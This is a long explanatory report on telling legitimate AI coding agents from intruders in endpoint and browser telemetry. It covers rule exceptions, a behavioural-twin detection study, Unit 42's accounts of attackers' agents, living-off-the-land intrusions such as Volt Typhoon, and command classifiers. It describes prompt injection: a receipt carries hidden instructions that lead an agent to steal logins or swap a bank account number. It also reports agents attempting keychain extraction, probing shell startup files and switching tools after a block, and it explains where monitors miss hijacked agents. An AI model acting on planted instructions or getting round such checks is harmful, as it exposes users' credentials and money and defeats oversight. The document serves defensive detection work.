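| Publication | The developer wanted to open the dashboard from elsewhere | An intruder was making a way in past the firewall |
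| Persistence | The dashboard had to stay online after a reboot | The intruder's way in had to survive a reboot |

The innocent explanation fits the details somewhat better. The LaunchAgents shared one application's name, and a small business dashboard would show advertising figures. Elastic also found the session searching for related running programs, which looked more like a check that they were still up than a search for security software. The Russian in some of the status messages shows only that someone involved used the language. But an outsider who had hijacked the agent could have published the developer's real dashboard in the same way, and the telemetry would have looked identical.

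The analyst still needs to know who asked for the tunnel. If the session's transcript contains a request from the developer to put the dashboard online, and the developer confirms writing it, the agent was doing what the developer asked. If the idea came from a web page, a downloaded file or the altered project notes, the agent was hijacked. Claude Code keeps session data in a folder in the user's home directory, according to Hernández and Lo Prete, so the analyst may be able to find the transcript there. Any other program running under that account can also access the folder, which is a reason to ask the developer as well.

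The alerts would be justified even if the activity turned out to be innocent. The session had sent a password in a recorded command and could have exposed an administrative application to the internet. Elastic advises treating such a case as high severity even when it looks like a developer's improvised setup.

Elastic's rules caught parts of the sequence, such as the unusual network connections and the new LaunchAgents, but no single rule covered all of it. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes a rule language that Cisco released in October to detect attacks that appear only across a series of harmless steps. Such a rule could have joined the four stages into one alert, but the alert would not have included the developer's request.

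Elastic also reviewed three shorter cases on other machines. In one, Claude Code used Python and a macOS scripting tool, both signed by Apple, to write JavaScript files to a temporary folder and run them. In another, Elastic's software blocked a Cursor session's attempt to extract decrypted passwords from the Mac's keychain and filter them for access tokens to Linear, a project-management service, and to tools connected to the agent. In the last, Claude Code downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection, tried to remove the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, and tested whether it could change a file that runs whenever a shell starts. Developers sometimes run unsigned programs of their own, so the download alone would mean little, but the test of the startup file is harder to explain as part of an ordinary installation.

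### Exceptions for known agents

Security teams have to change some detection rules because legitimate agents set them off. In the forum post *FP* (short for "false positive"), a user of the security company Rapid7's products complained that Claude Code triggered a high-priority alert whenever it looked for Python on a Windows computer. The search contained a wildcard, which the rule classified as an attempt to disguise a command. *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, reported that SentinelOne's software had quarantined Google's Antigravity agent as ransomware. Analysts who see many false alerts have less time for real ones. The security company Intezer classed 94.1% of AI-related alerts as noise, according to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026).

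Sophos has adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that detected text formatting attackers used to obscure PowerShell commands, after agents started to write PowerShell with similar formatting. The company expects to tune other rules for known agents, but wants some to keep firing because the activity is risky whoever starts it. It says defenders have good reason to flag activity such as decrypting browser logins and writing to the startup folder.

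The sharpest disagreement is over credentials. Security Arsenal's *AI Coding Agents and EDR False Positives* (2026) recommends lowering or suppressing credential-access alerts when a verified agent is the parent process (the program that started the one in the alert). The Hacker News would allow exceptions based on the parent process for oddly formatted commands and repeated downloads, but not for credential access. They differ on what the parent's identity establishes. Verification can confirm that the program is the real Claude Code, but not that the instruction to read the passwords came from the user.

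HawkinsOperations, a practitioner's personal site, defends a broad exception for PowerShell processes that Codex starts from its known installation path. The site argues that a malicious parent process would not match the path and would stay visible. That is true of separate malware running from its own folder, but not of a hijacked agent, which would still match the path.

In the earlier expense report example, one receipt contains hidden instructions to collect the browser's stored logins and send them to a website. The agent starts a shell, which runs a script that reads the logins and uploads them. These processes descend from the approved agent at its usual path, so an exception for all its child processes would suppress every alert about the theft. This mistake is hard to notice in testing because the exception works as intended when the agent is doing legitimate work.

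Griggs, in *Commanding attention*, describes attackers who abuse AI command-line tools such as Claude Code to steal credentials. detection.fyi, a catalogue of detection rules, includes one for coding agents that start deleting cloud servers, storage or user accounts. The rule cites a 2025 release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, in which the trusted program itself contained malicious code. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the code from running and no customer's resources were affected. If the code had run, a detection exception for everything the program started would have hidden what it did.

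Narrower exceptions can remove much of the noise at far less risk. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* lets Claude's Windows app read one settings file in its own folder, while other credential files still trigger the rule. Elastic's engineers recorded a 74% cut in noise from this kind of change. In *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026), Elastic's rule for another popular agent, they cut noise by 99% by excluding a few exact commands that list nearby network devices. The agent can still trigger the rule with any other command that starts a shell. These percentages measure how many alerts disappeared, not whether any of them mattered. However, it is hard to see what an intruder would gain from an exception for listing nearby network devices.

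The Rapid7 user exempted any command containing a file-name prefix that Claude Code adds to its PowerShell commands, and called this "zero-risk" in the company's environment so far. The exception applies to a single rule, so a hijacked Claude Code would still face all the others. But the prefix doesn't prove that Claude Code wrote the command. The user had considered also requiring the parent process to come from Claude Code's folder, which would have been safer. Swif, a maker of device-management software, warns its customers that CrowdStrike's product also limits a behavioural exception to one rule, rather than exempting a whole program.

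Elastic also treats an agent's presence in the process tree as a reason for closer scrutiny. In February 2026 it introduced a rule that raised a further alert whenever its endpoint software flagged a process descended from an AI agent, unless the detection was one of four named exceptions. By late November the company had changed the rule. The version that Elastic (2026) now distributes excludes nine detections and requires at least two different ones under the same agent process. It rates the combination critical, with a risk score of 99 out of 100. The change spares analysts a top-priority alert each time an agent does one odd thing. However, a hijacked agent that triggers only one detection, perhaps by reading a single password file, doesn't raise this alert either, so an analyst has to spot the original alert among the rest.

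## Can behaviour alone identify an agent?

The alerts that Sophos and Elastic investigated came mostly from rules about what programs do, and legitimate agents did many of the same things as intruders. Canale and Soulis argued in November 2026 that even a security team that has learned how agents behave cannot identify them by behaviour alone, and tested the claim on a Windows workstation. They were looking for unapproved agents rather than malware, but the argument applies to both.

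### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis divide what security software can observe about a running program into identity and behaviour. Identity consists of the strings that name a product or service, such as a publisher, a package or a web address. Everything else is behaviour, including which programs started which, and the number, timing and volume of connections. They also count the names of general-purpose components, such as python.exe, as behaviour, because these names show what a process does but not which product it belongs to.

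They write the footprint of a program *p* as

*x*(*p*) = (β(*p*), ι(*p*)),

where β is its behaviour and ι its identity. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector that uses only behaviour computes its verdict from β, so it must give twins the same verdict. Suppose *a* is an agent and *b* an ordinary script. The detector can flag both, which is a false alarm for the script, or neither, which means missing the agent.

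The proof is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say, so how much the argument matters in practice depends on how common twins are. An exact twin is easy to make. If an agent contacts a model's web service every few seconds and passes commands to a shell, replacing the model's address with that of a public software library turns it into an ordinary automation script with the same processes and pattern of connections. Near-twins are common on developers' computers. For example, npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and starts shells to run their setup scripts.

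A trojan that polls its server and passes the replies to a shell can be a twin of both the agent and the script.

Identity alone is not enough either, because a chat program connects to the same model service as an agent but may do nothing else on the computer. Canale and Soulis therefore look for a program that both connects to a known model service and runs shells or other tools.

Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that the argument is limited, because real agents and scripts seldom behave identically and may differ in timing. Models often stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent's next command may come right after the stream ends. A detector could measure both patterns without knowing the name of the service. They cite AgentPrint, which uses signals of this kind to identify the agent behind encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (a measure that combines missed cases and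 false alarms, where 1 is perfect). But this method requires a recording point on the network and models trained on each agent, and it yields a probability that is not tied to a particular process or user.

### The workstation experiment

To test the argument, Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that takes a snapshot of running processes and open connections. It compares the connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, then checks whether the process behind a matching connection has started a shell. It also looks for models running on the computer and for settings that point to an AI service.

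They compared it with two rules that use only processes and connections. The interpreter rule flags a program such as Python or PowerShell if it has an open encrypted web connection and a shell as a child or grandchild process. The any-program rule applies the same test to every program.

The test set had 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine benign workloads. Most of the agents kept open a connection to a real AI service, contacted it every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell each time. The components were AI software that does not act as an agent on its own, such as a script that queries a model but has no tools. They did not count towards the scores. The benign workloads were three exact twins of agents, five ordinary developer tasks, and a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting for an AI service. Canale and Soulis ran each case five times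 on one workstation and used the majority result.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged cases that were agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flagged. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | Agents found | Benign workloads flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 (0.43–0.95) |
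| Any-program rule | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 (0.52–0.98) |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument, but they also flagged an npm installation. They missed agents that did not fit the pattern, including one that used a model on the same computer and one that controlled a browser without a shell. The any-program rule flagged Claude Code among the workstation's real software, but it also flagged Windows Explorer and the code editor VS Code.

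The three twins account for much of the rules' low precision. Without them, precision would have been 0.90 for the interpreter rule and 0.91 for the any-program rule. A behavioural rule may therefore work quite well on an accountant's laptop that hardly ever runs scripts, but badly on a developer's laptop.

The intervals are wide because the samples are small. A detector that catches three agents in four would still catch all 12 about once in 32 attempts. A detector that raises no false alarms on nine benign workloads could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in three. Because the intervals overlap, Canale and Soulis do not rank the detectors. The intervals also do not account for the choice of test cases, which Canale and Soulis designed themselves.

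Agent Detector's perfect score is also partly due to tuning. An early version wrongly flagged the version-control loop. The next one missed all four agents whose AI service sits behind a shared content-delivery network, a set of servers that carries traffic for many unrelated sites. Canale and Soulis corrected both faults and reran the tests. The results on those five cases show that the corrections work, but not how well the program would do on new cases.

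Shared networks remain a problem even after the correction. Agent Detector cannot tell from an address on such a network which service a program is using, so it checks the computer's DNS cache, a temporary list of recently used internet names and their addresses. The entry for an AI service expires within one to five minutes, but an agent can keep its connection open for much longer. In a separate test, 12 agents stayed connected for six minutes, and Agent Detector could not identify the service behind any of their connections after 295 seconds. It normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent like this. Connections to Anthropic do not have this problem, because the company publishes a range of addresses reserved for its models.

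An agent that connects only intermittently is hard to detect, even when it connects to a reserved address. One synthetic agent called Anthropic's service every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments, and caught a connection and a shell together in only four. In the main experiment, three of the five runs detected this agent, so it counted as found. When Canale and Soulis repeated the experiment with administrator rights, all five runs missed it, and the number of agents found fell to 11 of 12. They traced the difference to the regular timing of the scans, which repeatedly fell at nearly the same points in the agent's cycle.

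EDR software records events continuously, so it could avoid much of this trouble. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that fires when a program looks up the name of an AI service and then starts a shell, though they did not test it. Continuous recording would not help with names missing from the catalogue, however. Agent Detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay server. Both behavioural rules caught this agent, but they would also have flagged a harmless agent that behaved the same way.

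The experiment leaves open whether better behavioural features would work. The synthetic agents used invalid access keys, so the AI services returned errors instead of a stream of text that a detector could recognise. The test set also contained no malware, so the results concern only the difference between agents and ordinary software, and a trojan might have behaved differently from either.

### Clicks, pointer movements and typing

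Websites can record details that EDR software usually does not, such as the path of the pointer and the timing of each keystroke. These details can reveal that a program is operating the browser, but they are much weaker evidence that the program is an AI.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser and compared them with recordings of people and with simulated bots. Three detectors that had only the categories "human" and "bot" classified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. Once the researchers added a category for agents, their detectors identified every agent session.

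The signal came from Playwright, the automation software that passed Claude's actions to the browser. Playwright clicks without the trail of small mouse movements that a person makes before each click. Two measurements, the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks with no movement before them, were enough to find every agent. Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to alternate between long pauses, while the model reasons, and short bursts of action. But they concluded that the automation software, not any sign of reasoning, revealed the agents.

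Developers also use Playwright for ordinary website tests. A test script without any AI could produce the same sudden clicks, and would then look the same as the agent on these measurements. The study does not rule this out, because the researchers generated the bot data from statistical distributions instead of recording real Playwright scripts. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while Claude filled in forms and read web pages, so part of the difference between them may be due to the tasks.

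Explicit markers of artificial input are no more conclusive. Browsers mark events as untrusted when a web page's own scripts create them, but they treat clicks made through Playwright as trusted. Windows can mark mouse and keyboard input that comes from a program instead of a device, but an agent, a trojan and a remote-support tool may all produce marked input.

Typing patterns vary widely between agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that some agents, including Claude and ChatGPT's agent, fill a text field in one step, while others press keys at intervals of a few milliseconds or tens of milliseconds. When a sentence in the user's request told the agents to type key by key, only Claude switched from filling to typing, with gaps of tenths of a millisecond.

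*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found instead that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT entered text one character at a time. The researchers could fully identify all six agents they targeted, but only on web pages built for the purpose. One page showed a button only while the pointer hovered over a panel, and just two agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it. The conflicting results for Claude and ChatGPT may reflect different versions or ways of connecting to the browser, so a detector trained on one version could easily fail on the next.

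Agents may also come to look more like people. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), which advises scientists who run online studies, lists very even typing and straight pointer paths as warning signs, but notes that newer models already vary their mouse movements.

These behavioural signs are of limited use for telling an agent from a trojan. A criminal who controls a trojan by hand might leave a pointer trail as natural as an employee's, and a criminal's script might click as abruptly as an employee's agent, such as Claude.

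### The traces of attackers' agents

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes intrusions in which criminals' AI agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Dekel and Fakterman work at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to a news summary, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), the team followed more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, the attackers planted a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through a website, and then handed the work to an agent.

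When the agent took over from a person, the median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity.

The agents' scripts were also more heavily annotated than most human intruders' would be. Faisal reports that in every campaign, the agents divided their shell commands with section headers and wrote overly descriptive comments. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts also contained notes in which the agent explained what it was doing and why.

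These traces are good evidence that the operator is an AI, but weak evidence that it is hostile. The legitimate agent that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded completed its loop every two seconds, not much slower than the attackers' agents. Models write headings and explanatory comments for developers too. Legitimate and hostile agents also both adapt to failure, as Codex did when it switched download tools after a block.

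The agents' goals are more telling. One of Unit 42's agents tried five privilege-escalation techniques in a row, which a developer's agent would rarely have reason to do. Where the commands arrive also matters, because coding agents do not normally send them through a company's public web application. A burst of tidy commands that would be routine on a developer's laptop deserves immediate attention when it comes through such an application.

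Even a confirmed AI operator has a person behind it. In these campaigns, people chose the objectives, for instance by telling an agent to target the payment system. The agents wrote new scripts as they went, so the scripts had no stable signature to link an attack to a particular group.

An agent's name does not show whom it works for either, because attackers use the same products as everyone else. IT Brew reported on another campaign that Unit 42 investigated, in which the attacker used an agent called Hermes, as well as Claude Code to test connections. There were also signs of Codex and Qwen Code. The attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes.

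The name of the model service can mislead in the same way. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) investigated an attacker who used agents to breach a company's network within hours. In its account of the case, Unit 42 warns that attackers can take over a company's own AI services, hide among the expected traffic and leave the victim to pay for the usage. A detector that checks the connection's destination would then find a service the company had approved.

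### A hijacked agent and its earlier self

The twin argument also has consequences for hijacked agents, though this is an inference that Canale and Soulis did not make and their experiment did not test.

Checking an agent's identity can distinguish it from other software, but cannot reveal that the agent has been hijacked. When an approved agent accepts an outsider's hidden instruction, the source of its instructions changes, but its process, publisher's signature and model service stay the same. A detector that checks only these three must therefore give the same verdict before and after the hijacking, just as a detector that checks only behaviour must give the same verdict on behavioural twins, which act alike but have different identities.

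The hijacking becomes visible only if the agent's actions change, or if it contacts a new destination. (Canale and Soulis count the name of any remote service as part of identity, but here it helps to separate the model service, which stays the same, from the other sites that the agent visits.)

In the expense report example, whether telemetry reveals the attack can depend on the outsider's aim. Sending the whole folder of receipts to another website would leave a record of a connection to that site. But if the hidden instructions are to replace the employee's bank account number in the report with someone else's, the agent opens the same receipts, writes the same spreadsheet and uploads it to the same finance website as it would for a legitimate report. A detector that records only processes, file names and destinations cannot distinguish the two. Someone would have to notice the wrong account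 number or find the instructions in the receipt.

Some changes are visible only in more detailed records. If a hijacked agent uploaded the receipts to the company's usual file-sharing service, but into a stranger's account, a log of website names would look normal, but the service's own log would show which account received them.

A visible change in an agent's behaviour does not prove a hijacking. The user may have asked for something new, or the agent may be misbehaving without any outside influence. An agent's activity also varies with every request, so two legitimate tasks may differ more from each other than a hijacked task differs from either. To interpret the change, an analyst has to compare the agent's behaviour with a reference, such as its past activity or the task the user assigned.

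## How are attacks that use only built-in tools detected?

A hijacked agent is a trusted program doing an outsider's work. Defenders faced this problem long before agents existed, because many intruders "live off the land", which means they bring little or no malware and use the tools already on the computers they break into.

Living off the land (LOTL) defeats the oldest antivirus method, which is to search files for fingerprints or byte patterns from known malware. PowerShell is the same file on a hacked computer as on any other, and it carries a valid code signature identifying Microsoft as its publisher. Only the instructions differ, and they arrive as text in a command, so the antivirus program has no malicious file to match. A company that blocked PowerShell everywhere would stop its own administrators from working. According to *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024),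 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine other agencies from five countries, defenders can wrongly assume that these tools are safe for every user because their fingerprints and signatures are trusted.

Public catalogues list tools that attackers can abuse. LOLBAS covers Windows programs, scripts and libraries, GTFOBins covers Unix, LOOBins covers macOS, and LOLDrivers covers Windows drivers. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 347 Windows programs in LOLBAS. Defenders can use these catalogues to decide which tools to watch, but an entry, like an ATT&CK label, does not show that a particular use is malicious.

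### Volt Typhoon

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. It broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis or war. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access*, an advisory that CISA issued with other agencies, describes a typical intrusion.

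The intruders usually entered through a flaw in an internet-facing device such as a firewall. They obtained an administrator's password and moved between computers with Windows's built-in remote desktop. They used PowerShell to search the logs for particular users and dates. Then they used built-in backup and database utilities to copy the file that stores a Windows network's accounts and scrambled passwords, so they could try to crack the passwords elsewhere. After that they did little except return for newer passwords. They probably copied the file from three servers at one victim over four years.

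They also deleted selected logs, and in some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, so as not to trigger an alert. The agencies found signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

The group is famous for living off the land, but it also left some foreign files that could be found. The advisory mentions a tunnelling program that the group planted on servers, the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, and what was probably an archiving program under a false name. Shoeb and colleagues' claim that the group used only signed Windows utilities is therefore too strong.

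Published accounts of the group's discovery mostly describe investigators tracing it from one victim to the next. Tom Burt, who oversaw Microsoft's threat intelligence, said its analysts had found the group's code while investigating an intrusion at a US port, according to OODA Loop (2023). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*, which relays a Bloomberg report, places this in Houston in 2021. The following year, US investigators approached Guam's power company about unusual network activity.

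In November 2023 the FBI called the assistant general manager of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to warn of intruders on its network, The Record reported. The intruders, a group known as Volt Typhoon, had been inside for about 300 days, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. The utility was already preparing to install network sensors from the industrial security company Dragos, and it sped up the installation after the call. The sensors captured network evidence that nobody had been collecting, which confirmed that the intruders were moving through file shares and remote desktop connections.

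### What CrowdStrike's 82% counts

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the share of malware-free detections at 82% in 2025, up from 79% in 2024 and 51% in 2020. People often cite this figure to show how common attacks that use only built-in tools have become.

The figure is a share of CrowdStrike's detections, not of attacks or victims. One intrusion could produce several detections, and the share could rise because the company added rules for suspicious behaviour. The report's overview gives the number without defining it. In the 2020 edition, CrowdStrike called an attack malware-free if its initial tactic wrote no file or file fragment to disk, according to CPO Magazine. This covered stolen passwords and code that runs only in memory, as well as legitimate tools, according to Dark Reading's *Most Cyberattacks in 2019 Were Waged Without Malware*.

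If CrowdStrike still uses that definition, the 82% includes attacks in which a thief signs in to a cloud service with a stolen password and never touches a built-in Windows tool. It also includes attacks in which the intruder signs in this way and installs malware an hour later. The trend is also uncertain. Dark Reading reported 51% for 2019 and the new report gives 51% for 2020, so the two series may not measure the same thing.

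ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* cites a similar-looking number from the security company Bitdefender, which found living-off-the-land techniques in 84% of major attacks. Many of those attacks may also have used malware. Both numbers suggest that scanning files is not enough, but neither measures the share of intruders who rely on built-in tools alone.

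### Suspicious arguments

Defenders have four main ways to detect these attacks. The example of a harmless download shows what each adds. Suppose a help-desk technician is fixing an accountant's scanner. She connects to his laptop through the company's remote-support tool, opens a shell and downloads a driver from the scanner maker's website with certutil, a certificate utility that can also fetch files.

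A command's arguments are the words after the program's name, which specify what the program should do. A simple rule can raise an alert when certutil's arguments include a web address, because managing certificates seldom requires one. The rule would flag the technician's command, but the analyst can see from the arguments where the file came from and where it was saved. A download from a well-known manufacturer's website is less suspicious.

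*Living Off the LLM* (2025) lists other signs that detectors look for, such as odd special characters, encoded text, and environment variables (named values that the system fills in) that hide part of a command. The technician's command has none of these. Fixed rules can easily miss commands, though. CISA and its partners warn that some commands also work when abbreviated, and a rule written for the full spelling won't match the short form.

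Researchers train classifiers on large numbers of commands. In early work from 2021, Barr-Smith and colleagues analysed Windows malware that uses built-in tools, a technique called living off the land, and Microsoft's LOLAL reduced the work of labelling commands by using the model to select which ones an expert should label next.

Shoeb and colleagues published a newer classifier, SENTINEL, in September 2026. One part uses BERT, a language model, to represent what a command means. Another processes the command character by character, which helps when an attacker has broken up or encoded the words. A third compares up to five commands from the same hour, and a fourth measures how much a new command differs from ordinary ones. A final layer combines the results into a label of malicious or benign.

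The dataset contains 7,049 commands, of which 436 are malicious. These came from documented campaigns, simulated attacks and known ways of abusing catalogued tools. A harder test used 50 Volt Typhoon commands from government and Microsoft reports, matched with 50 harmless commands that used the same utilities. Two security analysts agreed closely on the labels. The table compares SENTINEL with BERT alone and with TF-IDF, an older method based on word frequencies.

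| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary validation data | Accuracy on the Volt Typhoon test | Malicious commands caught in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | 99.4% | 92% | 94% |
| BERT alone | 99.3% | 74% | 58% |
| TF-IDF | 98.7% | 70% | 50% |

The first column is nearly useless as a guide to the others. Only 6% of the commands in the collection are malicious, so a program that labeled every command harmless would be right 94% of the time.

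SENTINEL caught 47 of the 50 Volt Typhoon commands, but it also flagged five of the 50 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. Judging by the accuracies in the table, both older methods also flagged five. If a company's administrators ran 2,000 similar harmless commands a day, a detector with that rate would raise 200 false alarms a day.

Shoeb and colleagues also report that SENTINEL caught 81.8% of malicious commands at a much lower false-positive rate of 0.1%. That result comes from the ordinary validation data, so one can't combine it with the 94%. The validation set held 1,058 commands, and the percentages are consistent with SENTINEL catching 54 of 66 malicious ones. That leaves about 992 harmless commands, so a 0.1% rate means one false alarm, and a second would have doubled the rate.

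The Volt Typhoon result is uncertain as well. Many of the test commands follow the same templates, so the researchers estimate that the test is equivalent to about 50 independent commands. Their 95% confidence interval for the accuracy, 84.8% to 96.5%, is what 100 independent commands would give. With 50, the interval would be roughly 81% to 98%. About a quarter of the malicious commands also resembled catalogue examples in the training data.

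### Did the tests include real administrators' work?

A classifier will look better than it is if the harmless commands in its test come only from office workers, because the hardest commands to judge are those of administrators, who use the same tools as intruders. SENTINEL's test is better than most in this respect, because its 50 harmless commands came from real company logs and the researchers matched them to the attacks by tool and number of arguments.

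The wider collection is less convincing. It includes 3,847 harmless commands from 50 workstations over six months, or about three per workstation per week. By comparison, Hernández and Lo Prete's agent, described earlier, started 64 programs in ten seconds. Shoeb and colleagues removed only about 400 duplicates and near-duplicates, which is too few to explain the low count. Someone presumably narrowed the logs down beforehand, but they don't explain how. Another 1,523 commands came from administrative scripts on GitHub, which may be tidier than what people type during a repair. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested SENTINEL on a large company's telemetry, and they report no test on AI agents' commands.

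*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) used a language model to generate its data, basing malicious commands on a list of known abuses and harmless ones on a list of each tool's standard functions. A critic then checked the labels. In one example labeled malicious, Windows's file manager opens a shortcut named like an invoice. The critic confirmed the label because it considered this highly suspicious, but an accountant might open a shortcut to an invoice several times a day. Such data can teach a classifier the textbook uses of a tool, but they are a poor test of how often the classifier would flag a real help desk's legitimate work.

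### Unusual parents and children

The second method is to check which program started which. CISA and its partners give the example mentioned earlier of a word processor starting a shell. A command that shows the current user's name means little by itself but deserves investigation when a document launched it. A text editor starting a network tool on Linux is similarly odd, as is a spreadsheet starting a script on a Mac.

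For the scanner driver, the process tree shows that the company's remote-support tool started a shell, which ran certutil, and this is consistent with a repair. If the same command had come from an invoice the accountant opened in Word, an analyst would have good reason to isolate the laptop. The support tool's presence doesn't prove that the activity is legitimate, because criminals also break in through genuine RMM tools.

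A process tree without command arguments can mislead. A support tool that starts a shell and then certutil might be installing a driver or downloading malware. *DefendCLI* (2025), a study of how to investigate attacks from their commands, notes that even a malicious chain of processes can't be analyzed without knowing which commands ran. Program names can mislead too, but most Microsoft utilities on Windows store their original name inside the file, so security software can detect renamed copies.

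### Rarity within an organisation

An action that is strange in one company may be routine in another. CISA and its partners advise defenders to learn how their own staff normally use each tool that attackers could abuse. Even a utility that runs often may always run under the same account or with the same arguments, which makes any other use stand out.

In the scanner example, company records might show that the help desk had downloaded drivers with certutil on 40 laptops that month, which would make the alert look like ordinary maintenance. If nobody had used certutil this way before, the analyst would want to check for a repair request. She couldn't tell from rarity alone whether the file was a driver or malware, because the first download of either would be equally rare.

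Gelman and Bergeron report in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25* that searching for unusual commands often produces so many false positives that it becomes expensive and inefficient. They instead used the technique to find unusual but harmless commands as training data for a classifier.

SENTINEL had similar results. Its fourth part learns to compress and reconstruct harmless commands, then flags commands it reconstructs poorly as unfamiliar. At the threshold the researchers chose, it flags about 5% of harmless commands, which they say would mean thousands of alerts a day in a large company. Removing this part changed SENTINEL's accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. The researchers recommend it as an optional aid to analysts.

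Volt Typhoon shows the opposite error, in which a real intruder goes unnoticed. An intruder who has an administrator's password and works office hours may do nothing unusual. If the intruder has already been there for years when a company first measures its normal activity, that baseline will include the intruder's habits.

### Causal graphs

The fourth method joins events into what researchers call a provenance graph. Each program, file and network connection is a point, and each event, such as a program writing a file, is an arrow. A process tree contains only the arrows for one program starting another, so the graph can connect events that the tree does not.

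For the technician's download, the graph might show certutil writing the driver file, an installer reading it, and the new driver communicating only with the scanner. Graphing is the first of the four methods to show what happened after the download.

Suppose instead that the file was malware and a scheduled task ran it the next morning. The malware reads the browser's saved passwords and contacts an unknown server. The process tree shows it under Windows's task scheduler, with no link to the previous day's shell, but the graph connects the two because certutil wrote the file that the scheduler later ran.

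This approach is suited to detecting Volt Typhoon's theft of the account database. Windows's database engine records when someone creates, opens or closes a database. CISA's advisory lists the relevant entries and recommends checking them because they stay on a computer longer than the security log does. A backup alone could be routine, but it is much harder to explain if it is followed by a new copy of the account database in a temporary folder and then an archive of that copy.

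SENTINEL can compare only commands run within the same hour, as Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge, but Volt Typhoon could wait for months. At one victim, the intruders took a network administrator's browser history and returned about four months later for the same person's saved passwords. A graph can connect those visits only if the company has kept records of both.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) argues that results for graph-based detectors are difficult to compare across papers. Researchers can also introduce accidental clues when they collect events and build the graph. For example, if all the attacks in a dataset involved one unusual folder, a model could score well by recognising the folder. The study proposes using common labels, splitting training and test data by time, and repeating runs. Its own model, Theseus,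 showed its clearest gains on the dataset with the most informative records, which suggests that better logging may matter as much as a better model. A company can't infer its own false-positive rate from these benchmark scores.

### What the agencies advise

CISA and its partners published their guide on 7 February 2024, and its version history lists no later revision. They based it partly on exercises in which CISA's own teams used publicly known techniques to attack government and other networks, and defenders rarely noticed.

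Much of the advice is about logging, because default settings seldom record enough. The agencies want organisations to log full commands, PowerShell activity and the use of key Mac tools, and to send copies of the logs to a central store where an intruder cannot change or delete them. Such copies would have made Volt Typhoon's deletion of local logs much less effective. In August 2024 the agencies published a separate guide to event logging, which CISA (2024) linked to the growing use of living off the land. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's text lists four priorities: an approved logging policy, central access to logs, secure storage, and a detection strategy for the relevant threats.

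The 2024 guide also covers baselines, which are records of normal activity to compare new events with. It recommends recording which tools and commands administrators use, at what hours, on which devices and in what order. It also suggests limiting administrators to a small set of tools, logging those thoroughly, and blocking or raising alerts on the rest. Rare activity is then more informative, because fewer legitimate tools produce noise.

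The agencies also warn against broad exceptions. Their attack teams often found that companies had exempted PsExec, a Microsoft tool for running commands on other computers, because administrators used it regularly. Intruders could then use it to spread without triggering an alert. An exception for everything a coding agent starts has the same flaw.

### What carries over to agents

Suppose the accountant's expense-report agent finds that the scanner has stopped working and runs the same driver download on its own. The arguments look the same, so the certutil rule fires again. The parent process is the agent, which starts shells all day, so the parent-child relationship is a weaker clue than it would be if Word were the parent. A command's rarity within the company is an even weaker clue, because an agent writes new commands for each task.

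Improvisation has also become less useful as a sign of an intruder. CrowdStrike describes a case at a US law firm in which an intruder persuaded an employee to grant access through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help tool. The firewall blocked the program the intruder had brought for copying files out, and within ten seconds the intruder had switched to Google Drive. An agent may also switch methods after a block, as Codex did with its download tools. The law-firm case was different because a stranger was trying to move the firm's files to an outside account. CrowdStrike's analysts detected the activity before the copying was complete.

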